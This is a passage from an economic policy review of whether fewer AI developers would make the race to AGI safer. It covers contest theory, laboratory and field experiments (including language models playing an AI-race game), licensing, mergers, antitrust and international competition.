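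Suppose that V is 50, I is 10, D is 100 and the AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. The leader expects −20 and the follower −40, so each competitor wants to lead. If D is 200, the leader expects −60 and the follower −80, so leading is still better by 20. The worse catastrophe doesn't make anyone more cautious, but it widens the suicide region from values of V between 17 and 83 to values between 17 and 150.

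The probability of a catastrophe still affects whether a firm wants to lead, because an unsafe AGI earns its owner nothing. If the chance of safety fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the value of V above which a competitor would want to lead would rise from 17 to 33. Evidence that a catastrophe is likely could therefore restrain firms slightly, even where evidence that it would be severe could not.

This assumes that the rival will deploy if the firm does not. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −20. According to the paper, a leader who was sure no rival could deploy soon would go back to weighing its own costs and benefits. The argument therefore explains why firms keep racing once they expect others to race, but not why they expect it.

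The model has two competitors, and the paper says only that the cancellation would also hold with more. The number of competitors could matter through those expectations. Suppose a firm in the example thinks that, if it holds back, each rival has an independent 30 per cent chance of deploying. Holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that at least one rival deploys is below 50 per cent. That chance is 30 per cent with one rival, so the firm waits, and 51 per cent with two, so it deploys. On these assumptions, going from three firms to two would end the race, but going from five to three would not.

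Giving the follower a share of the prize also weakens the incentive to be first. If the follower kept 40 per cent of V, the leader in the example would expect −32 and the follower −28, so each would rather follow. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, an intermediate prize increases investment because teams have to invest to win it, whereas the follower here gets its share without spending anything. Revenue from second-best AI models probably keeps more companies in the race and also makes each somewhat less eager to deploy first.

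Danger can even attract competitors. If a firm believes that its own AGI would be safer than a rival's, the catastrophe no longer cancels out when the firm compares leading with letting the rival lead. A firm that puts its own chance of safety at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50 gains an extra 10 from leading when D is 100, and an extra 20 when D is 200. The paper calls this the saviour premium, and cites Anthropic and xAI as companies whose leaders have justified competing by pointing to the shortcomings of others. Frightening news may therefore not reduce the number of competitors, since the people most worried about AI may be the most determined to compete.

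### What a count of competitors can reveal

The ways companies enter and leave the AI race make them hard to count. In 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which left the number of companies unchanged but put two research programmes under one management. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had trained its own large models. Inflection survived as a company but stopped competing at the frontier. A limit on companies would treat these two cases in the opposite way from a limit on research programmes. If every programme can cause an accident, as in Gan's variant with a fixed hazard for each firm, it is better to count programmes.

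Size and rank do not determine which companies to count either. If the same company leads for years, removing those far behind may change little, as with the weak bidders in the all-pay auction. If the lead changed often, a company in fourth or fifth place would still have a real chance, as in a lottery contest, so a limit that removed it would reduce total spending. But a change at the top of a public ranking may only reflect who released a model most recently.

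Open-weight models make entry cheaper, because a newcomer can skip much of the early work if the best open models are close to the frontier. In the example above, halving the set-up cost from 20 to 10 raises the number of firms from two to five. But free models also take customers from companies that charge, which shrinks the prize and makes entry less attractive. Knowing how far open models trail the frontier is therefore not enough to predict how many firms will compete.

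The largest companies' spending is an equally rough guide to the cost of entry. Much of what they spend on data centres serves customers who rent computing or use their older products. Entry depends on the smallest amount a newcomer would need to spend to catch up, and a research breakthrough could lower that amount even while the leaders' budgets were rising.

A regulator would have to set the limit below the number of firms that would stay in anyway, and low enough to remove some that affect the leader's behavior. With half a dozen serious competitors, a limit of six might only stop future entrants, while a limit of three would force out companies that have already spent large sums. A regulator cannot tell from the number of firms alone whether the industry is above the critical number in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, since two industries with five firms each could be on opposite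 sides of it.

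## What experiments and field data show

The models above assume that competitors calculate their best choices correctly. In experiments people often don't, and the size of their errors depends partly on how many rivals they have. Because nobody can run a trial that closes AI companies at random, the evidence comes from studies of students bidding for small prizes, of programmers, biologists, vehicle inspectors and banks, and recently of people and language models playing the role of AI companies.

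### Bidding against three, seven or eleven others

In *All-pay auctions*, Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) had 120 undergraduates bid in groups of four, eight or twelve, with five groups of each size. In each of ten rounds, the highest bidder won 100 points, worth 5 Israeli shekels, and everyone paid their own bid and then saw all the others. The paper prints every bid, so the first four rows of this table can be calculated from it.

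| Prize of 100 | 4 bidders | 8 bidders | 12 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending, first round | 254 | 427 | 493 |
| Total spending, average of last five rounds | 182 | 263 | 248 |
| Spending per bidder, average of last five rounds | 46 | 33 | 21 |
| Highest bid, average of all rounds | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Equilibrium total spending | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equilibrium spending per bidder | 25 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
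| Equilibrium highest bid | 57 | 53 | 52 |

The groups of students spent far more than the prize was worth. In equilibrium, a group's total spending should exceed the value of the prize about half the time, but it did so in 141 of 150 rounds. Only 4 of the 120 students finished with a profit, and 102 lost money.

As the theory predicts, people with more rivals each spent less. The effect on total spending is less clear. Over the last five rounds, groups of four spent about 30 per cent less in total than groups of eight, while groups of eight and twelve spent about the same. Gneezy and Smorodinsky conclude that total spending stops depending on the number of bidders once people have some experience, because the differences in the last round are not statistically significant. But that test compares only five groups of each size.

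Many people in the larger groups gave up. After the first few rounds, only three or four people in a typical group were making serious bids, regardless of group size. Cutting a group from twelve to eight would therefore mostly have removed people who had already stopped competing. This is similar to setting a licensing limit above the number of companies that would stay in the race anyway.

In the experiment, the highest bid was lowest in the smallest groups, contrary to the theory. (The paper's text gives 91 for groups of four and 87 for groups of eight, but the printed bids show the reverse.) The theory predicts that in equilibrium the highest bid rises slightly as the number of bidders falls, which is one reason to fear that closing AI companies would speed up the leader. But the differences in the experiment were small, and the winner usually bid almost the whole value of the prize in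 groups of every size.

Whether AI companies would overspend in the same way depends on why the students did. A taste for gambling is an unlikely explanation, because Gneezy and Smorodinsky calculate that the students would have to value a coin toss that pays either 50 or 100 points at 92 points or more. Mistakes explain more of the overspending. Most equilibrium bids are low and nobody can bid less than zero, so mistakes tend to raise spending, and a larger group makes more of them. This explanation fits the first round well. Spending then fell by about half in groups of twelve but only by about a fifth in groups of four, perhaps because mistakes cost more in a large group and people learned from them faster.

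Companies that train a new model every few months also have chances to learn. A race towards one decisive system would offer few such chances, so the first round may be a better guide to that kind of race than later rounds. In the first round, groups of four spent 40 per cent less than groups of eight.

### What changes when only two are left

Overspending is common with three or more bidders but often disappears with two. *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?* (Davis and Reilly, 1998) found that four bidders together paid 470 cents for a 200-cent prize. When 52 students at the University of St. Gallen bid for a prize of 100 over ten rounds, groups of three spent 111 on average and pairs spent 84. Neither figure differs significantly from the equilibrium total of 100, but there were only 14 pairs and 8 groups of three.

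The pairs also differed from each other much more than the larger groups did. The average bid was 5 in one pair and 93 in another, whereas in groups of three it ranged from 22 to 47. Two people who bid about 5 each are close to a truce, since one of them wins the prize for almost nothing. The pairs resemble Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, which might either pause together or race forever.

*Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports a similar difference in experiments about ordinary markets. Participants played firms that chose how much to produce. Together they earned most if all of them held back, but each could gain by producing more. Pairs sometimes held back. Groups of three tended to produce the equilibrium amount, and groups of four or five never held back together.

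If slowing down AI research resembles holding back production, this is good evidence that two companies could slow down together more easily than four. It gives much less support for limiting the number of companies to four instead of five. Real companies also face competition law, which treats agreements to hold back production as harmful to customers.

Whether people overspend also depends on how they pay. In a war of attrition, rivals keep paying until all but one have given up, so the winner pays only as much as the last rival to quit. *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2007) compared this with the ordinary all-pay auction and found the usual overspending in the auction but systematic underspending in the war of attrition. A company that builds a data centre before knowing its rivals' plans is more like a bidder in the auction. One that pays month by month while watching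 its rivals is more like a player in a war of attrition, and may give up sooner than theory predicts.

People overspend in lottery contests too. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found a median excess over equilibrium spending of 72 per cent. If this excess were the same for every number of firms, two firms competing for a prize of 100 would spend 86 in total instead of the equilibrium 50, and five would spend 138 instead of 80. Cutting the field from five to two would then save 52 instead of 30. The real saving might be larger, because Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) varied group size in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, and their estimates suggest that people in larger groups choose less rationally.

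### How programmers respond to more rivals

Economists have used records from TopCoder, a platform that runs programming contests, to study how the number of rivals affects the quality of the work. Unlike students bidding for a few shekels, the contestants have to discover a solution to a problem and write software that implements it.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analysed 9,661 programming contests in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*. With more competitors, the typical programmer did worse, which they interpret as a loss of effort. But more competitors also made an exceptionally good solution more likely, as the argument for parallel search predicts. The loss of effort mattered more on problems where the right approach was fairly clear. On highly uncertain problems, the loss of effort was smaller and the best result improved as competitors joined.

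AI companies work on both predictable and uncertain problems. Making a known method work with more computing power is fairly predictable, so removing a competitor might not slow it. Finding a new method is uncertain, and fewer companies might take longer to do it. Safety research might also take longer, because a method that reliably controls a very capable model would be an exceptional solution. If so, having fewer companies would slow both dangerous and protective discoveries.

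These averages leave out differences between programmers. In *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) examined 2,775 programmers in 755 contests. The platform assigned programmers to groups at random, so the number of rivals did not depend on how attractive a contest was. Most programmers did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

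The all-pay auction model with private valuations predicts this pattern. The coding result is unusually convincing because assignment was random. It is also evidence against the worry that a smaller field would make the leader faster, since the leading AI companies presumably correspond to the most skilled programmers.

However, these contests differ from AI development in several ways. They had many more entrants than there are leading AI companies, so the result applies to adding a rival to an already large field. They were also short, and programmers could respond to rivals by concentrating harder but not by raising more money. The researchers measured the quality of the solutions but nothing resembling safety, and faulty code lost a programmer points without harming anyone else.

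### Taking risks against one rival or seven

*The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the number of competitors and measured how much risk they took. Each of the 178 participants was given 100 closed boxes, one holding a red chip and the others green chips. Participants chose how many chips to collect, and green chips helped them win a prize of 1,000 points. Anyone who collected the red chip lost all their green chips and a further 50 points, so someone who collected 40 chips had a 40 per cent chance of this loss.

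Participants competed in pairs or in groups of eight for 20 rounds, without finding out what their rivals had chosen. In some groups the person with the most green chips won, while in the others each green chip worked like a raffle ticket.

| Average number of chips collected | Pairs | Groups of eight | Equilibrium, pairs | Equilibrium, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most green chips wins | 38 | 51 | 45 | 61 |
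| Green chips are raffle tickets | 36 | 35 | 25 | 38 |

When the largest collection won, people with seven rivals took much more risk than people with one. Someone who collects cautiously can beat one rival fairly often but will rarely beat seven. Under the raffle rule, the number of rivals made no measurable difference to risk-taking. As people gained experience, they took slightly more risk in the groups of eight where the largest collection won, and less in the other groups.

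This is probably the most relevant laboratory result for the claim that fewer competitors are safer. It suggests that whether the claim holds depends on how decisive a lead is, as in several of the models. The experiment supports Armstrong and colleagues when the top score wins, but under the raffle rule it does not show the fall in risk-taking that Polborn's model predicts. However, it doesn't test Polborn's model directly, because a red chip hurts only the person who draws it.

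More competitors could still cause more accidents even if nobody became less careful. Under the raffle rule, a group of eight drew an average of 2.8 red chips per round and a pair drew 0.7, although each person took about the same risk. When the largest collection won, the figures were 4.1 and 0.8. If every red chip were an accident that harmed the public, most of the benefit of a smaller field would come from having fewer people taking risks. Gan's variant with a fixed hazard for each firm works the same way.

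Cutting the number of competitors from eight to two is a bigger change than most AI proposals would make. In equilibrium, when the largest collection wins, competitors collect an average of 57 chips if there are five of them, 51 if there are three and 45 if there are two. A cut from five to three might therefore affect each person's caution about as much as a cut from three to two. Nobody has tested these smaller cuts, and the experiment had only six groups of eight under each rule.

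### Rushed proteins, lenient garages and risky banks

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used field data to study whether competition lowers the quality of work by biologists who determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. These scientists want to publish first, and they deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records standard measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein used information available before each project began to estimate its likely importance. Structures with higher estimated importance attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

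Hill and Stein found that the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. If the pattern arose only because important proteins are harder to work on, it should have been about as strong among these scientists.

This is good evidence that the fear of losing a race makes skilled people work faster and less carefully, but weaker evidence about the number of competitors, because the most valuable projects attracted the most rivals. A scientist might hurry because there are five rival teams or because the discovery would make a career. If the prize causes most of the hurry, removing some rivals without shrinking the prize would help less than the raw comparison suggests. A poor structure also does limited damage, since another team can improve it later.

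Competition can also weaken a check meant to protect the public. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more of the cars they tested and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Drivers want their cars to pass, and those with several garages to choose from can go elsewhere.

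How far this applies to an AI company depends on its customers. A business that fears errors and leaks may prefer a carefully tested model, so competition could make AI companies more careful about those dangers. But customers gain nothing directly when a company spends six months studying a risk that would fall mainly on other people, and they may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. The result applies more closely to outside auditors. If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, competition among many auditors could make audits more lenient, however many AI companies there are.

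The longest-running dispute about competition and risk concerns banks. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that a bank protected from competition has a valuable business to lose and therefore avoids gambling with it. Suppose a gamble would earn a bank an extra 5 but has a 10 per cent chance of ruining it. A bank whose future business is worth 80 should refuse, because its expected loss is 8. If new competitors cut that value to 40, the expected loss falls to 4 and the gamble becomes attractive. Keeley found that large American banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses, and that greater competition had helped make banks riskier.

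Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) later challenged this conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They pointed out that banks with little competition charge more for loans. Their borrowers then need riskier projects to repay, so protecting banks from competition can make their loans riskier. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) model two opposing effects of competition in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*. Cheaper loans make each borrower less likely to default, but they also leave banks with less income to cover the defaults that do happen. In this model, the risk of bank failure can fall at first as more banks enter the market and then rise.

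Schaeck, Čihák and Wolfe (2009) compared 45 countries in *Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?* and found that banking crises were less common where banks competed more intensely, but more common where a few banks held most of the business. Both findings can hold because a few large banks may compete fiercely, and many small ones may hardly compete. A regulator who reduces the number of AI companies might likewise find that the remaining ones compete just as hard.

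Keeley's argument seems to fit AI better than the argument about borrowers, which has no obvious counterpart in AI. A profitable company has something to lose from a disaster, and like an insured bank it would leave others to bear most of a very large loss. If having fewer rivals made AI companies more profitable, it might also make them more careful. But economists who studied many banks and failures still disagreed about the effect of competition, and the AI industry is much smaller and has not yet had a comparable disaster.

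### People and language models playing AI companies

Researchers have also begun to test how people behave in games about AI itself. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an online experiment in which 340 people completed the two-company game of Safe and Unsafe choices described earlier, with a prize of 100 points. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

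Two players who always choose Safe each expect 59 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects 27 points when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent. Yet people chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reanalysed the data. The planned comparison found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. In a version the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, people chose Unsafe more often.

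The results at 60 and 90 per cent are plausibly similar because the first unsafe step carries little risk in both cases. In a race of nine rounds against someone who always chooses Safe, a player can break the tie and win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once. The risk of losing everything is then 7 per cent if the maximum is 60 per cent and 10 per cent if it is 90. The player can expect about 100 points in either case, compared with 59 for staying safe, but this strategy becomes dangerous when the rival also chooses Unsafe.

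Players reacted to their rivals. When a player had chosen Safe last time and the race was about level, the odds that they would choose Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. But when the analysis accounts for some pairs generally taking more risks than others, the figure drops to 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction may therefore come from these differences between pairs.

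*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* takes its title from a less robust result. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the odds rose slightly with a larger lead. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance and warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

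Every player in this experiment had exactly one rival, so it does not test the effect of the number of competitors. The researchers list the constant rivalry among the study's limitations. If people answer one unsafe choice with another, more rivals might matter a great deal. If each rival independently chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one unsafe choice by a rival in a given round would be 56 per cent with one rival and 96 per cent with four. But people might ignore a single reckless company among several, or respond only to the leader.

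*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, tested language models in the same game and added races with three, four and five companies. In the first five rounds of the two-company version, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent. The races with more companies used two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself.

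| Share of Unsafe choices | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model's choices move steadily in one direction as companies join the race, and the researchers warn that the figures do not isolate the effect of the number of companies. Earnings per round also change with that number. If every company chooses Safe, each earns 0.33 points per round in a race of three, nothing in a race of four and −0.2 in a race of five. Companies that choose Safe in the largest race therefore lose points until the end, which could encourage unsafe choices regardless of what a model expects its rivals to do. The instructions also get longer with more companies, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

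It is also unclear whether language models understand such a race. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Telling a model to play an executive with the greatest appetite for risk, instead of the smallest, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own appetite for risk, measured before the game, was almost unrelated to their choices. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in these experiments, although they are a cheap way to find faults in a design before recruiting anyone.

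### An experiment that would test the number of competitors

None of these studies varies only the number of competitors in a race where one player's carelessness endangers everybody. Spadoni and Potters vary the number, but each player's risks affect only that player. Hill and Stein measure both speed and quality, but in their data the number of rivals rises with the value of the discovery. The AI race games include a choice about safety, but the human players always have one rival, and the language models' earnings change as companies join.

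A better design would assign people at random to races of two, three or five companies and keep the prize and the earnings per round the same in all of them. In each round, players would divide a budget between speed and safety and keep whatever they did not spend. The researchers could separately measure total spending, spending per company, safety and the leader's speed. A disaster would wipe out every player's earnings, including those of careful players.

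Experiments should also vary the cause of the disaster, because the models make different assumptions about it. In some races the risk would depend only on the winner's safety, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. In others every company's research would add to the risk, as in Gan's model, or only the most reckless company would determine it, as in Polborn's. If people behave as the models predict, extra rivals should usually make them less careful when only the winner's safety matters, and more careful when the most reckless company determines the risk. When every company's research adds to the risk, the effect could depend on whether each company's contribution shrinks as others join, so that rule would need two versions.

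Such an experiment is affordable. If groups varied about as much as in the experiment with the chips, 40 groups of each size would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points on a scale of 100. That would take 400 people for each version of the disaster, or 1,600 in total. Fernández Domingos and Han paid each participant at most £7, and at that rate payments would total at most £11,200.

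To see what happens when a competitor disappears, the researchers could run further races of five and remove one player halfway through. Comparing races of different sizes would not show this. They could remove the leader in some races, the second-placed player in others and the last-placed player in the rest. They could also vary whether the remaining players inherit the departing player's budget, since Gan's model and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model make different predictions about what firms would do with it.

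## Whether entry can be limited, and what could be limited instead

A government that wants fewer AI companies has to decide which ones must stop, whereas an experimenter can remove a player from a game at will. Companies will spend money to influence the government's decision, so a limit on competitors can create another contest over which companies may continue.

### What firms would spend on a licence

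Under a licensing scheme, only companies with a licence could train frontier models. Such a scheme would probably include a compute threshold, below which companies wouldn't need a licence. The threshold wouldn't limit the number of large developers, and regulators would have to keep lowering it as better methods made smaller training runs dangerous.

If the regulator issues a fixed number of licences, firms will compete to get them. Suppose five equal firms would otherwise compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100. If only two may race, each expects a profit of 25, so a licence is worth 25. Suppose also that the licences go to the two firms that spend the most on qualifying, and that no firm recovers what it spends. Competition in such an all-pay auction leaves equal firms with no expected gain, so together they spend 50 on average, the full value of the two licences.

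| Five firms, prize of 100 | Value of a licence | Spending to qualify | Spending in the race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One licence | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Two licences | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Three licences | 11.1 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| No limit | – | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The limit makes the race itself cheaper, but the firms spend more in total than they would without it.

What firms spend money on to win a licence may matter more than how much they spend. Lobbying merely wastes the money. But if the regulator announces that the most capable firms will get licences in a year's time, firms will spend the money on capability, and the limit will speed up the race before it takes effect. The regulator could weaken this incentive by judging firms on their capability at a past date, provided that news of the plan had not leaked before then. It could also award licences for good results in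 safety tests. Firms would then spend the money on passing the tests, which helps if the tests measure safety well.

An ordinary auction, in which only the winners pay, avoids the waste. The five firms would bid each of the two licences up to 25, and the government would collect 50, but it would have to limit each firm to one licence. Otherwise, a firm that already held one could outbid its rivals for the other, which would be worth 75 to it and at most 25 to them. With both licences, the firm could win the race with almost no spending.

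An auction also admits the firms that most want to win. In Polborn's model, these include the most reckless competitor, which determines the danger and is therefore the one a regulator would most need to exclude.

A regulator could instead license every company that meets a standard. The cost of meeting the standard would then determine how many firms compete. In the earlier example of free entry, adding a compliance cost of 5 to the set-up cost of 10 would reduce the number of firms from five to three without the regulator setting a limit. In practice, the companies that left would tend to be those with the least money, which are not necessarily the least careful.

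### Mergers and OpenAI's promise to stand aside

Companies can also reduce the number of competitors by merging or forming a joint project. They choose their partners, and competition authorities decide whether to allow the deal. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a merger makes the race safer if it puts the leader further ahead and more dangerous if it helps a follower catch up.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

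In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower would lose nothing by making this promise if everyone knew the teams' capabilities. In the earlier example with capabilities of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0, the leader's safety is 0.8. The second team values a rival's success at half its own, so its expected payoff is 0.4. If it stands aside, the leader is 1.0 ahead of its nearest rival and can be completely safe, which raises the second team's expected payoff to 0.5. But this works because the second team could not have won anyway. A real company in second place may still win, and it has customers and investors to think about.

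The promise may no longer guide OpenAI. In April 2026 the company published new principles under the name of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) notes that they leave out the commitment to step aside. The new principles do not necessarily repeal the Charter, so the promise's formal status is unclear. Altman had also written that month that the way to deal with the lure of AGI was to share the technology broadly so that nobody controlled it alone, which is hard to reconcile with helping one project to finish first.

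Even when the promise clearly applied, OpenAI alone would have judged whether a rival shared its values, and a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals will rarely decide that one does.

### Sharing discoveries so that a laggard stays out

A leader might also persuade weaker competitors to stop by giving them something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that have made different numbers of AI discoveries. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings its owner a continuing income, which the two states split once both have the discovery. Any discovery at the frontier may also turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains and the loser loses in every period.

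Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

In one of the draft's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, research succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and each period of research by one state causes each state an expected accident loss of 0.25. Under the bargain, the laggard gains knowledge as fast as it would from its own research and saves 1.25 per period. In return it gives up its chance of winning, so it accepts only if it is far enough behind for that chance to be small.

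The leader keeps its word only if the laggard is close. A leader that was certain to win anyway would gain about 8.6 over time by withholding one discovery, and would lose only 2.7 from the laggard's accidents in the race that followed. In the example, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind, because at one the laggard would rather race, and at three or more the leader would stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the leader has too little to fear and the bargain fails at every gap.

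If the leader paid the laggard money instead, the gap would widen until the leader no longer had a reason to pay. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard can still resume the race, although in some cases only payments work. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the deal holds even though the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

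The draft's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had first negotiated a simple ban. They added the guarantees about civilian technology after other countries objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade. About 40 countries are now capable of building nuclear weapons, and nine have them. But security guarantees from allies also help explain why most of the capable countries don't have them, and some research cited in the draft finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons.

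Among AI companies, this kind of bargain would remove followers that were close enough to worry the leader but not close enough to expect to win. A company further behind would get no offer, so it might spend heavily to become enough of a threat to get one. The leader would also need a separate bargain with every serious follower, including any that appeared later.

### Competition law

Unlike a treaty, a bargain between companies would face an obstacle in competition law. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a drug company can break that law by paying a rival to keep a cheaper version of its drug off the market. An AI company that traded discoveries for a rival's promise to stop research could face a similar legal challenge.

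Agreements to slow down also carry antitrust risk. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that opponents could portray them as deals between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. Gan explains that the Justice Department judges joint ventures and standards that qualify under it by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Gan thinks this supports treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements about prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

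In September 2026, nine days after Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to "pace the frontier", the Associated Press reported a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally coordinating a slowdown. The suit argues that this could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

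Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of combining regulation with an exemption. He called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request a ruse.

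Other officials think companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, inviting the companies to bring their concerns to the department. The department is reportedly considering new guidance. The existing model is a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. It covers technical warnings and defences, so it would help companies tell each other about a dangerous flaw but would not settle whether they may agree on a release date.

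Legislation would avoid much of this problem, because companies that obey a legal limit are not making an agreement with each other. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to mergers and private agreements, but a much smaller one to licences or a speed limit passed by Congress.

People would still suspect that large companies want rules in order to exclude small ones. Bueno de Mesquita suggests another reason in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Either motive would lead a company to call publicly for regulation, but a company that only wanted relief from pressure from its closest rivals would accept rules that left small developers alone.

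### Rivals abroad

A US limit would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Foreign rivals reduce the benefit of closing a domestic company. If three American and two Chinese firms were racing on equal terms, closing one of the American firms would reduce the field from five to four. In Gan's main calibration, that would not lower the probability of catastrophe.

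They also limit how long a country can hold back. In the same calibration, two firms take almost ten months longer than three to get through the takeoff period, which would use up most or all of the American lead. The common rule that Gan considers best for the industry would take 51 months longer. A government could at least lift a speed limit if a foreign rival caught up, whereas it could not quickly rebuild a company it had closed.

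Amodei wants to make the lead last by combining domestic regulation with controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and by stopping Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also wants stronger protection for model weights and a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. These measures are also meant to limit entry, by restricting what foreign competitors can buy or copy. If they slowed Chinese developers, a domestic limit would have more time to work, but it would have less if they led China to pool its resources and speed up.

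The alternative is a limit that binds both sides. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Countries in such a pact would still need to agree on a speed and check that the others kept to it.

### Companies that have already invested

A limit introduced now would also affect companies that have already built data centres. Closing one of these companies would not recover what it has spent, so a limit can save only future spending. The owners will resist, although compensating them could cost far less than they invested.

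In the earlier example of three firms that share a market worth 30, each earns 10 by staying and could sell its equipment for 8, so a firm would leave for a payment of 2. The two that remained would each earn 15 instead of 10, so a levy on them could easily cover the payment. But without a law authorizing it, the payment might look like an illegal deal between rivals. And if firms expected further buyouts, some might enter the market just to collect one.

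An excluded company could stop training frontier models and stay in business by renting out its data centres or using them to run older models. This would reduce the company's losses from exclusion, but it would also keep the chips and staff together, so the company could quickly return to frontier training if the rules changed.

### Changing what a firm gains by going faster

Some proposals would change firms' incentives without changing the number of firms. In Gan's analysis, firms go too fast because they compete for a prize and because they ignore the danger they create for others. The proposals address different parts of this problem.

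| | Reward for getting ahead | Danger to others that a firm ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer firms (Gan's main version) | Smaller | Smaller |
| Common rule on pace | None, if everyone complies | None |
| Windfall clause | Smaller | Unchanged |
| Liability | Unchanged | Smaller, if the firm can pay |
| Higher compute prices or safety subsidies | Mostly unchanged | Unchanged |

A common rule on pace has the largest effect but gives each firm a strong reason to cheat. When three firms all keep to the slow pace that Gan considers best for the industry, a firm that secretly finishes a month earlier raises its expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent. The extra danger it creates lowers that payoff by less than 0.1 per cent. The rule would therefore need reliable inspections and penalties.

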